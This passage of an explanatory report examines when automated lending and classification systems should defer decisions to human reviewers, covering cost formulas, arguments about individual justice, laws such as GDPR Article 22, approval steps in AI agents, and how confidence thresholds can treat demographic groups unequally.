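| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no results reported back | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the reviewer's typical curve, since the network loses at most 0.4 points without feedback on whether the reviewer was right. Feedback helped somewhat more when the reviewer's accuracy dropped in a way not covered in training. The small loss is encouraging for lenders, which could not supply feedback within the day because they may wait years to learn whether a loan officer was right.

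Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' actual answers in their original order. The recurrent network beat the ordinary one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated gains. With 200 answers per worker, the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance. This replay is the study's best evidence because, unlike the simulated reviewers, real people find some images harder than others.

The other two tests used adjusted or invented curves. For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the curve from a study of tired radiologists but exaggerated the changes so that differences between methods would show. AUROC, here the chance that a patient with a condition scores higher than one without it, rose from 0.79 to 0.84. With an emergency department's curve, it rose from 0.77 to 0.81. For offensive tweets, the recurrent network gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points with three invented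 curves.

In all the simulations, reviewers' accuracy depended only on the position in the sequence, so sending a reviewer fewer cases never gave them a rest. If the system stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it gets no new results from them and can't detect that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. They also warn that an employer could use records of reviewers' results to monitor its staff.

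### When a learned rule is worth its cost

A confidence threshold is enough when reviewers are about equally good at every type of case, and more complex methods may add little even when their skill varies. On the tweets, with a simulated reviewer who was worse at one dialect, Mozannar and Sontag's network was 92.9% accurate and comparing two models was 92.4% accurate. A rule that used the reviewer's true accuracy for each dialect reached only 93.2%.

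The lender should therefore first test whether its reviewers' accuracy varies among cases with similar confidence. It could have them decide 200 old hard applications, half with unreadable documents and half with thin files, at a cost of 20 units. Accuracy near 90% on one half and 50% on the other would be clear evidence of a difference. A gap between 88% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but it would hardly matter, because reviewers would still beat the model's 60% on both halves.

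If one visible feature explains the difference, the lender can write the rule by hand, without a surrogate loss, and defer low-confidence applications that contain a document the model can't read. At 20 units saved per 1,000 applications, the savings cover the cost of the test after the first 1,000.

A learned rule makes sense when the reviewers' strengths depend on so many details at once that nobody can write them down, but it takes more data. If the lender needs reviewers' decisions on 1,000 old applications, it pays 100 units and recovers them only after 5,000 new applications, assuming the same saving and ignoring the cost of building the system. If most of its loan officers will have left by then, it should keep the threshold or use a method that can adapt to new reviewers.

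## Sending consequential decisions to a human whatever the model's confidence

In the example so far, a given kind of mistake costs the fictitious lender the same amount whoever the applicant is. But wrongly refusing a loan that would have prevented an eviction does far more harm than wrongly refusing a small overdraft. This difference is the reason for having a significance trigger.

Some people defend this rule by arguing that mistakes on important cases do enough harm to justify paying a reviewer to prevent them. Others argue that a person should make certain decisions even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the model. Testing whether reviewers make fewer mistakes than the model could refute the first argument, but it has little bearing on the second.

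### When higher stakes justify a review

Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, with L = 1 for an ordinary loan. The lender should defer when

L × (model's error rate − reviewer's error rate) > cost of a review,

where both error rates are those for the kind of case in question.

Suppose the reviewers would get 150 of all 1,000 applications wrong, or 15%. As before, 60 of these errors are on the hard applications. The other 90 are on the 800 easy and middling ones, an error rate of 11.25%. The penalty for each review is still 0.1.

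| Applications | Model's error rate | Reviewers' error rate | Review pays when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 11.25% | never |
| Middling | 20% | 11.25% | 1.14 |
| Hard, unreadable documents | 40% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Hard, thin credit files | 40% | 50% | never |

Applications of middling difficulty are worth deferring if a mistake costs even slightly more than on an ordinary loan. Easy applications are never worth deferring, because the reviewers make more than twice as many mistakes on them as the model does, and higher stakes make those extra mistakes more expensive.

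For easy and middling applications, the rule is the same as deferring when confidence is below 1 − 0.1125 − 0.1/L, where L is the cost of a mistake relative to one on an ordinary loan. This threshold is 78.75% for an ordinary loan and 87.75% when a mistake costs ten times as much. It never rises above 88.75%, a limit set by the reviewers' accuracy. If expense is the only consideration, a significance trigger is therefore just a confidence threshold that rises with the stakes.

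Suppose that 100 applications have L = 10 and contain the same mix of cases as the full 1,000. The total loss is 165 units if the model decides them all and 160 if the reviewers do, so sending every important case to a person barely helps. If the reviewers decide only the middling applications and those with unreadable documents, the loss falls to 112.75.

The loan that would prevent an eviction, which the model would refuse with 97% confidence, fails this test. If the model is calibrated, it is wrong about 3% of such cases, and the reviewers would have to do better than that. (Loans of this kind may be rare in the lender's data, so it should check the 3% before relying on it.)

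Higher stakes can still justify a better review. Two loan officers who worked separately on an easy application and checked every document might be wrong only 3% of the time, compared with 5% for the model. If their review costs 0.5, it is worthwhile when L is above 25.

The result also depends on whose losses L includes. If the lender wrongly refuses the loan, it loses a customer, but the applicant may lose a home. The case does not look consequential if L includes only the lender's loss, so someone has to decide to include the applicant's loss too.

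### Judging the particular case

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human decisions on grounds other than accuracy. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve "individual justice", the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalizing from earlier cases.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) discussed this idea earlier, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls individualized or particularized justice. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that general rules could not deal rightly with some matters, including human behaviour.

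A trained model gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features. Suppose two applicants have identical files, each showing three missed payments two years ago. One was gambling at the time, and the other was nursing a dying parent. The lender could add a field for illness in the family, but the model would then judge the second applicant by how other people with sick relatives had repaid. Adding more fields would make the groups smaller, but the model would still be generalizing from other people. A human reviewer can look at information outside the file and consider mitigating circumstances that nobody listed in advance.

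The cost formula can show how much reviews of this kind add to the total cost, but it can't justify them. Suppose the lender already defers the applications with unreadable documents, at a total cost of 145 units. Of the remaining applications, the model refuses 150 easy ones, 150 middling ones and 50 with thin files. The lender then promises that a person will decide every case the model would refuse. The 350 extra reviews cost 35 units and, if error rates are the same for refusals as for approvals, add about one error. The total rises to 181.25 units, more than the 165 for full automation. A lender or a legislature may still think that people are owed a human decision, but it can't claim that the extra reviews prevent enough mistakes to offset their cost.

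One objection is that people generalize too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This suggests that many defendants who appear before a human judge are judged by something close to a simple rule. The result doesn't show that judges would ignore an unusual fact if they heard one, since a model can fit most decisions well and still miss the exceptions. The paper gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons for letting a judge override an algorithm. But a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and has three minutes for each file is unlikely to deliver individual justice.

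Many people feel wronged by automated decisions. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which participants worried about arbitrariness, generalization and loss of dignity. The style of explanation affected perceptions of justice mainly when the same person saw several styles, so a lender can't count on a better-worded letter to remove these worries. However, the experiments measured perceptions, and people may also perceive an unfair human decision as fair.

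### The case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right of this kind. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible justifications:

- overall accuracy
- the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons
- the quality of the state's reasoning, including whether it treats people as individuals
- wider effects on society, such as a shift of power towards the state and large companies.

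He finds that none of them supports a general right. Officials often act without giving reasons, and the people who design an algorithm build their reasons into it in advance. He also argues that individual rights are a poor remedy for concentrated power, because scattered individuals seldom use them in a way that changes the balance of power.

Huq points out that a human decision is not necessarily more individual than a machine's, since an official can rely on statistics and a machine can have detailed evidence about one person. Governments require seatbelts and vaccinations because of evidence about whole populations, and he sees no obvious reason to forbid such evidence in other predictions.

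He finds the objection stronger when the state wants to establish what someone did in the past. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner is out and believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it is blue from looking at it. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner made an unlucky guess, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen showed. Punishing people on statistical evidence like the owner's does not deter them, because their conduct makes no difference to whether they are punished.

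By this reasoning, a lender may use statistics to predict default, but a benefits agency that accuses a claimant of fraud should have evidence about that claimant. Huq doubts that even this creates a right to a human decision, because deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's, and a machine might also be given the individual evidence.

The hardest case for Huq is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person looked into the result. Huq answers that every system, including criminal trials, makes mistakes, so the question is whether the system as a whole was flawed. Human review of each case may well add more errors than it removes, and the time might be better spent on audits and improvements that help everyone. He tentatively proposes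 a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

He also describes how, in 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a machine-learning tool that identified defective water pipes and rely on human judgment instead. People then found defective pipes at a far lower rate than the tool had.

Supporters of human review can reply that an audit helps future applicants but doesn't give Taylor a home. A better model given the same wrong record would also have refused her. This is a strong argument for review when someone outside the system can spot the mistake, though a well-run correction process might work just as well.

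Another reply is that Huq himself considers machines unsuitable where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and for decisions with an ethical component. A lender may need to predict whether an applicant will repay, but whether to excuse payments missed while nursing a parent is partly an ethical question, of the kind Binns wants humans to judge. Huq and Binns therefore disagree less about what machines can do than about how many decisions are purely predictions.

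A lender that sends important cases to reviewers for the sake of individual justice should therefore ask them to judge something other than whether the applicant will repay, which the model already predicts. If reviewers may only forecast repayment, an applicant whose case is easy to predict gets a less accurate forecast than the model would have given.

### Contesting a decision and answering for it

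Another reason for involving people is that applicants can argue with them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes two grounds for contesting a decision. A decision is normatively contestable if it gets the facts wrong, as when a student is punished for cheating they didn't do. It is epistemically contestable if it misjudges what the available information supports, as when a lender rates someone as high-risk although their details point to a low risk. People refused a loan can rarely use the normative ground, because they can't prove that they would have repaid, but they may be able to show that the lender misjudged what their details supported.

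Someone with the authority to change the decision then has to consider the evidence. But this is a reason to have a person available after the decision, and only a weak reason to have a person make it. Human involvement can even make a decision harder to contest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that when a person decides with a model's advice, the applicant also has to find out how that person used the advice.

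Unlike software, a human decision-maker can also be held responsible, but the wrong person may be blamed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. Yet the detectives had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

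### Policies that assume human oversight works

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. The documents rarely cited evidence that oversight would achieve its purpose, and none defined "meaningful" precisely.

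He concludes from research on how people work with algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. Requiring oversight can do harm, because it reassures the public and lets an agency keep an algorithm it should have fixed or abandoned.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds the court's position contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve one.

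Most of this evidence concerns people who see an algorithm's recommendation. In a deferral system, the reviewer can decide without seeing one, and so can't follow it blindly. The lender has stopped using the algorithm for the cases it defers, which is what Green recommends when an algorithm leaves out something essential and can't be repaired. His criticism still applies if a lender uses its careful handling of a few important cases to defend a poor model that decides the rest.

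He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human role works, and get public approval before using it. A lender could apply the same standard on a smaller scale by testing its reviewers on old files before promising anyone a human decision.

### Turning significance into a rule

Software can defer "important" cases to a human only if someone has defined "important" as conditions it can check before the decision takes effect.

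The simplest rule is to send a human every decision that has a legal effect, such as cancelling a contract or denying a social benefit. This rule is easy to check because it depends only on the type of decision, but it treats a refused welfare payment of £20 like one of £2,000. A lender can refine it by comparing the loss with the person's income or savings.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on time as well as on the decision itself. A lender can reverse a wrongful refusal next week, but that doesn't help an applicant whose eviction is on Friday. If the harm would occur before an appeal could be completed, a human has to review the case before the decision is made. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making accounts for both duration and reversibility in its four impact levels, which run from brief and reversible effects at level I to permanent and irreversible ones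 at level IV.

Vulnerability is harder to detect. A refusal does more damage to someone who is ill or already in debt, but a lender may not know about either, and using a model to guess could be intrusive and wrong. The lender could instead ask applicants whether a refusal would put their home or essential services at risk. Some people will say yes just to reach a human, so the lender should check how often this happens before relying on the answer.

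Many organizations would review only adverse outcomes, such as refusals. This saves time, but reviewers can correct only one kind of mistake. Suppose the model refuses 100 middling applicants, 20 of whom would have repaid. If reviewers misjudge 11.25% of both good and bad applicants, they will approve about 18 of those 20, but also 9 of the 80 who will default. Total errors fall from 20 to about 11. But if a bad loan costs the lender 4 units and a lost customer costs 1, its losses rise from 20 to about 38, before paying for the reviews. Reviewing only refusals mostly benefits applicants, which may be the purpose, but it doesn't help those who are approved for loans they can't repay.

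### AI agents and actions that can't be undone

Reversibility matters even more for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails and changing files. OpenAI designed Operator, a web-browsing agent it released in January 2025, to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and to decline some tasks, including banking transactions. Anthropic said later that year that Claude Code, its programming agent, could read files by default but needed approval before changing code. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, published in January 2026, states that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

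Under these rules, a human signs off on the model's decision instead of making it, as they would in deferral. An approval takes only seconds, so the formula seems to favour asking for one whenever a mistake would be serious, provided the user catches some of the mistakes. If the user clicks "yes" every time, the error rate is the same with approval as without it, and the interruption isn't justified however high the stakes are.

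### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) traces the idea to a French law of 1978. It also reports that the European Data Protection Board, which advises on the GDPR, reads the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right.

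An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under the article, a lender that qualifies for the contract exception can therefore let its model refuse people without first deferring to a human, as long as it offers these safeguards afterwards.

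A person who rubber-stamps the model's output doesn't count as human involvement. Under the Board's guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and considers other factors. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that courts and regulators also examined reporting lines and staff training, though several courts accepted quite limited human involvement. A system with human involvement must still comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its requirement of fairness.

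The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores but left the lending decisions to banks. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee announce a decision that was effectively determined by the score.

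The wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which would clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted a position, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported. The existing article applies until the two agree.

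Other laws use different triggers and ask different things of the humans involved.

| Law | Trigger | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | The person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system, which includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
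| Canada's directive (2021 text) | A federal decision with a high or very high impact (levels III and IV) | People must have specific points at which to intervene, and a human must make the final decision |
| California's privacy regulations | A significant decision, for example about lending, housing or work, made without human involvement | A human must be able to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision |
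| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | An adverse decision in which a high-risk system was a substantial factor | The person can appeal, with human review if technically feasible |

Only Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision in every case above a certain level of impact. The UK and Colorado laws mainly provide for review after the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns supervision of the system, so a lender could comply with it while the model decided most applications alone. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

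California's regulations give businesses that already use automated decision systems until 1 January 2027 to comply. People can then opt out of the automated decision, although a business can often offer an appeal to a human instead. In September 2026 the state also passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone, which applies based on the type of decision. Colorado's legislators voted in 2025 to delay the date their act would take effect.

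### When only some people get a human decision

A process may have adequate human input overall and still make solely automated decisions about a subset of people. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) call this selective automation. A lender could truthfully tell a regulator that its reviewers study half of all applications with care, but that review doesn't help the other applicants, whose cases the model decides alone.

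Every deferral system saves labour by automating some decisions and sending the rest to people. If Article 22 is meant to protect each individual, the fictitious lender has to apply it to each route through the system, and good reviews on one route can't make up for having none on another. The lender has three routes: automatic approval, automatic refusal and deferral. Automatic refusal clearly needs either a human decision or one of the legal exceptions, with its safeguards.

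It is less clear whether an automatic approval counts as a significant decision. Binns and Veale ask whether significance depends on the effects a decision could have had or only on those it did have. An approved applicant was not refused, but the same automated step could have refused them. If potential effects count, the lender needs a legal basis for automatic approvals as well. If the lender redesigns the system so that the model can only approve or defer, the model alone will not refuse anyone, but some people will wait longer for an answer.

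That delay also makes it harder to say at which step the decision is made. The choice to defer is itself automated, and for someone who needs the money on Friday, waiting a week for a reviewer may matter as much as a refusal. Earlier automated steps can also settle the result before any human sees the case. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt gives the example of an algorithm that estimates how much people are willing to pay and so influences human decisions about insurance, housing, credit and recruitment. Because a human makes the final decision, the estimate can fall outside Article 22. The SCHUFA judgment, which came after her review, closes this gap only where the final decision draws strongly on the automated result.

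Selective automation also limits how much individual justice deferral can achieve. Binns warns that using human judgment unevenly can create inequities of its own. With a confidence threshold, the applicant who missed payments while nursing a dying parent may get a hearing only if something else in the file makes the model unsure. Another applicant with the same history and an otherwise ordinary file is refused with high confidence, and no one asks why the payments were missed. A significance trigger can correct this only if it depends on what the applicant stands to lose, not on how unusual the file looks.

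## How a single confidence threshold can treat groups unequally

Applying the same confidence threshold to everyone can affect groups differently. Suppose the fictitious lender defers the hard band of its 1,000 applications, which come from two groups. Group B has more hard applications because fewer of its members have borrowed before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy applications | 440 | 60 |
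| Middling applications | 240 | 60 |
| Hard applications | 120 | 80 |
| Deferral rate | 15% | 40% |
| Model's error rate on all applications | 14.8% | 23.5% |
| Selective error | 10.3% | 12.5% |

Delay may harm members of group B, since they have to wait for a reviewer much more often. Raising the threshold can also make the model's decisions about one group less accurate, but here the model's error rate falls in both groups.

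The longer waits may be worth it. If the reviewers get 15% of cases wrong, they make 12 mistakes on group B's hard applications, where the model would have made 32.

Better confidence scores won't make deferral rates equal across groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that these rates are equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. If a model is calibrated within each group, its average confidence in a group equals its accuracy there. So if it is less accurate on group B than on group A, its average confidence is also lower on group B, and the two groups' deferral rates will differ at some thresholds.

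If a model is calibrated within each group, raising the confidence threshold won't make it less accurate for any group, because its accuracy on the cases it keeps equals its average confidence in them, which can't fall as the threshold rises. Accuracy can fall for a group if the model is overconfident about that group.

### How a higher threshold can lower a group's accuracy

Take another invented example, in which a model makes 900 predictions about a large group and 100 about a small one.

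| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong at first | 810 and 90 | 60 and 40 | 870 and 130 |
| Accuracy at first | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Removed by a higher threshold | 60 and 60 | 30 and 5 | 90 and 65 |
| Right and wrong afterwards | 750 and 30 | 30 and 35 | 780 and 65 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 96% | 46% | 92% |

The higher threshold removes half of the small group's right predictions but only an eighth of its wrong ones, so accuracy on the remaining predictions falls from 60% to 46%. In Doku's terms, the small group has an inversion zone. His binning test would miss it if the lender binned both groups together, because their combined accuracy rises.

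*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains this through the distribution of margins. With two classes, the paper measures confidence as half the natural logarithm of the model's estimated odds that its prediction is right, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.69 and 95% becomes 1.47. The margin is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, so a mistake made with 95% confidence has a margin of −1.47.

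A threshold of τ on this scale removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of m or less, accuracy on the remaining cases is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

The numerator is the share of cases that are correct and above the threshold, and F(−τ) is the share that are wrong and above it. In the small group, many correct predictions have margins just above zero, while most mistakes have margins far below zero. Raising the threshold therefore removes mostly correct predictions.

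### Results on five datasets

Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets where models were known to rely on a misleading cue, one that often accompanies the right answer but has no necessary connection to it. They treated each combination of true label and cue as a group, and trained the models in the ordinary way, without information about the groups. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage.

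| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | A support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

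Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as coverage fell. But on CelebA, the more confident the model was about someone in the worst-performing group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

Even when every group becomes more accurate, some can improve much more than others. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%. This cut the worst group's error rate by less than a third and the next group's by more than three quarters.

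Jones and colleagues judge whether a threshold favours some groups by comparing the real system with a "group-agnostic reference", which keeps the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but draws them at random from all groups. In the invented example, the real system keeps 780 of 870 right predictions and 65 of 130 wrong ones. Keeping the same shares in the small group would leave about 54 right and 20 wrong, an accuracy of 73%, compared with 46% under the real system. On the five datasets, the real systems did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

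These datasets show what can happen when a model relies on a misleading cue, but not how often it happens in lending or medicine. The problem can be serious. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to rely on the tube as a cue. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

### When accuracy must rise or fall

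Jones and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy for a group whose accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never improves it for a group whose accuracy at full coverage is below 50%.

One condition is that the group's margins are spread symmetrically around their average. The other, which the paper calls left-log-concavity, is that each step to the left of the average removes at least as large a share of the remaining cases as the previous step of the same size. Bell curves meet both conditions, and so do symmetric mixtures of two bell curves.

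This happens because when accuracy is below 50%, the middle of the distribution is on the wrong side of zero. The correct predictions are then further out in a tail than the incorrect ones, so raising the threshold removes a larger share of the correct predictions than of the incorrect ones. This fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%.

The small group in the invented example starts at 60% accuracy, so the theorem doesn't explain its decline. Its margins can't meet both conditions, or its accuracy would have risen. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device also started above 50%, but their margins were skewed towards confident mistakes. Their accuracy first rose and then fell, which Jones and colleagues don't explain.

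They also derive a condition that must hold for thresholding to do at least as well as the group-agnostic reference on the worst group at every threshold. If the model is wrong on 30% of the worst group and 10% of everyone else, cases with confidence at or very near 50% must be at least three times as common in the worst group, relative to group size. A rising threshold defers those cases first, so the worst group's deferral rate must at first be at least three times as high. A lender that requires equal deferral rates will therefore give the worst group less than its share of the improvement in accuracy.

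### Training for equal accuracy at full coverage

A confidence threshold tends to magnify existing gaps between groups, so Jones and colleagues tried reducing those gaps before applying the threshold. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over everyone.

The resulting models had much smaller gaps at full coverage. When Jones and colleagues lowered coverage, the worst group's accuracy improved consistently on all five datasets, at a rate close to the group-agnostic reference's. Small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

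The theory doesn't guarantee this result. The effect of a threshold depends on the whole distribution of margins, and two groups can have the same accuracy but very different numbers of confident mistakes. In these experiments, group DRO also made the distributions more alike, although it isn't designed to.

Like the fairness penalty of Madras and colleagues, the method requires data on each person's group during training, but not when the model makes decisions. A lender without this data can't even check whether its current threshold has the problem.

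### Abstention and the balance of outcomes

A threshold may reduce errors without making outcomes more equal. Rosenblatt and Witter let models abstain on their lowest-confidence predictions and measured the effect on statistical parity, which requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. Abstaining reduced the error rate on all five classification datasets. The gap in positive decisions between groups sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, much as it did when the models abstained at random. The pattern was similar for equalized odds.

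The table shows some of their results for predicting income from US census data. The gap is the difference between the groups' shares of positive decisions, in percentage points.

| Method | Cases decided | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 22% | 18 |
| Random abstention | 88% | 22% | 17 |
| Abstention on the most uncertain cases | 83% | 18% | 19 |
| Cut-offs chosen to equalize positive decisions | 100% | 23% | 3 |

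The abstaining model in the third row uses the simple uncertainty measure that Rosenblatt and Witter found to be well calibrated. It makes fewer errors than the model that decides every case, but the gap between groups is practically the same. This is to be expected, because if a model correctly predicts that one group has higher incomes, removing the doubtful cases leaves that difference in place.

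Some measures improved. The gap in predictive parity, which compares how often positive decisions are right in each group, fell from 5.7 to 3.4 points. But random abstention also reduced it to 4.4 points, and the results varied by about 3 points between runs.

Rosenblatt and Witter also examined which people the models left undecided. The features that differed most between the cases the models decided and the full data tended to be protected attributes such as sex and marital status, but with one exception the differences were small. Unequal deferral is therefore a risk to check for, but it isn't certain to occur. All of these measures cover only the model's own decisions, so fairness across the final decisions also depends on the human reviewers.

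### Changing the confidence score

The inequality in waiting also depends on how the model measures its confidence. Sahoo and colleagues tested three models that classify pictures by comparing them with text labels. They set each threshold so that the model would answer about 80% of images, and compared two scores:

- the lead of the best label over the second-best, which with two classes ranks images exactly as ordinary confidence does
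- the strength of the match with the best label alone.

For the three models tested on Waterbirds, coverage of the least-answered group was 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 percentage points below overall coverage with the first score. With the second score, these gaps shrank to 4.2, 4.0 and 6.2 points, but the overall error rate rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. The first score is affected by whether the bird matches its background, and it changed when Sahoo and colleagues put the same birds on different backgrounds.

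A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that a score is better, because a lender could make its deferral rates more equal by adding random noise to its confidence scores, and it would then catch fewer mistakes. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compared the second score with noisy versions of the first. In the main Waterbirds tests, the second score had an error rate 2.1 to 3.3 percentage points lower than noisy scores with the same gap.

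The advantage disappeared on NICO++, a set of pictures of 60 kinds of object in six contexts. The second score's effect on the gap ranged from a 0.3-point increase to a 4.3-point decrease, and it raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding noise to the first score worked better than using the second.

The study partly confirms the findings of Jones and colleagues. With the first score, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six comparisons on Waterbirds, for example 28.1% against 22.7%. No comparison on NICO++ showed this gap. A lender can't assume that a score that worked well on one kind of data will treat groups more equally on another.

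### Abstaining only when the evidence rules out both answers

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) object that confidence thresholds most often defer decisions about people in small groups, because the model has seen few similar people. They sorted the people in Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, into cells whose members have identical recorded features. Cells of 25 or fewer people contained 37% of the non-white people and 9% of the white people.

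The classifier gives the same answer, "all repay" or "none repay", for everyone in a cell (a group of applicants with identical files). It abstains only if the evidence rules out both answers. Suppose k of the n applicants in a cell repaid. The method starts by treating every repayment rate as equally likely, then updates this to a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. From that distribution it calculates the probability that all of another n such applicants would repay, and the probability that none would. It rules out an answer if its probability is too low.

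If 3 of 6 applicants repaid, there is about a 5% chance that none of another 6 would. The standard of proof is too strict for this to rule out either answer, so the classifier picks one consistent with the larger groups to which these applicants belong. If 51 of 100 repaid, the chance that all or none of another 100 would repay is practically zero. The classifier therefore rules out both answers and abstains, and the lender can pass the case to a person.

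The classifier abstained on 50.4% of the people in Adult, 9.6% in COMPAS and 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset. On the remaining cases, it was more accurate than three other models. Its lead was largest on COMPAS, where it got 77.6% right and the others between 67.4% and 68.7%.

This is weak evidence, because O'Neill and Costello measured accuracy on the records they used to build the classifier. COMPAS has fewer than four people per cell, so a method that can give each cell its own answer will appear accurate on those records. O'Neill and Costello leave testing on held-out cases to future work.

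The rule also defers cases that a lender would want to automate. If 970 of 1,000 applicants with identical files repaid, approving such applicants would be right 97% of the time. But it is extremely unlikely that all of another 1,000 would repay, so the classifier would abstain. At the significance level used for the Adult dataset, about two dozen defaults are enough to rule out approving everyone, whether 100 or 1,000 applicants share the same file.

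This probably explains why so much of the Adult dataset went undecided. The classifier abstained on only 63 cells, but those cells averaged about 360 people each. Because the classifier defers large groups instead of small ones, members of small groups avoid extra waiting but get automated decisions based on little evidence about people like them.

### Common and separate thresholds in UK discrimination law

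*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines confidence thresholds under the UK's Equality Act 2010. The act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and disability in services to the public, including financial services. In the arrangement the paper studies, a loan officer decides every case but doesn't see the model's prediction when the model is unsure. Full deferral separates applicants more sharply, because a person decides the uncertain cases and the model alone decides the rest.

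A single threshold may be indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. If group B were an ethnic minority, a claimant could point to its 40% deferral rate, compared with 15% for group A. The disadvantage could be longer waits and more exposure to the habits of individual loan officers.

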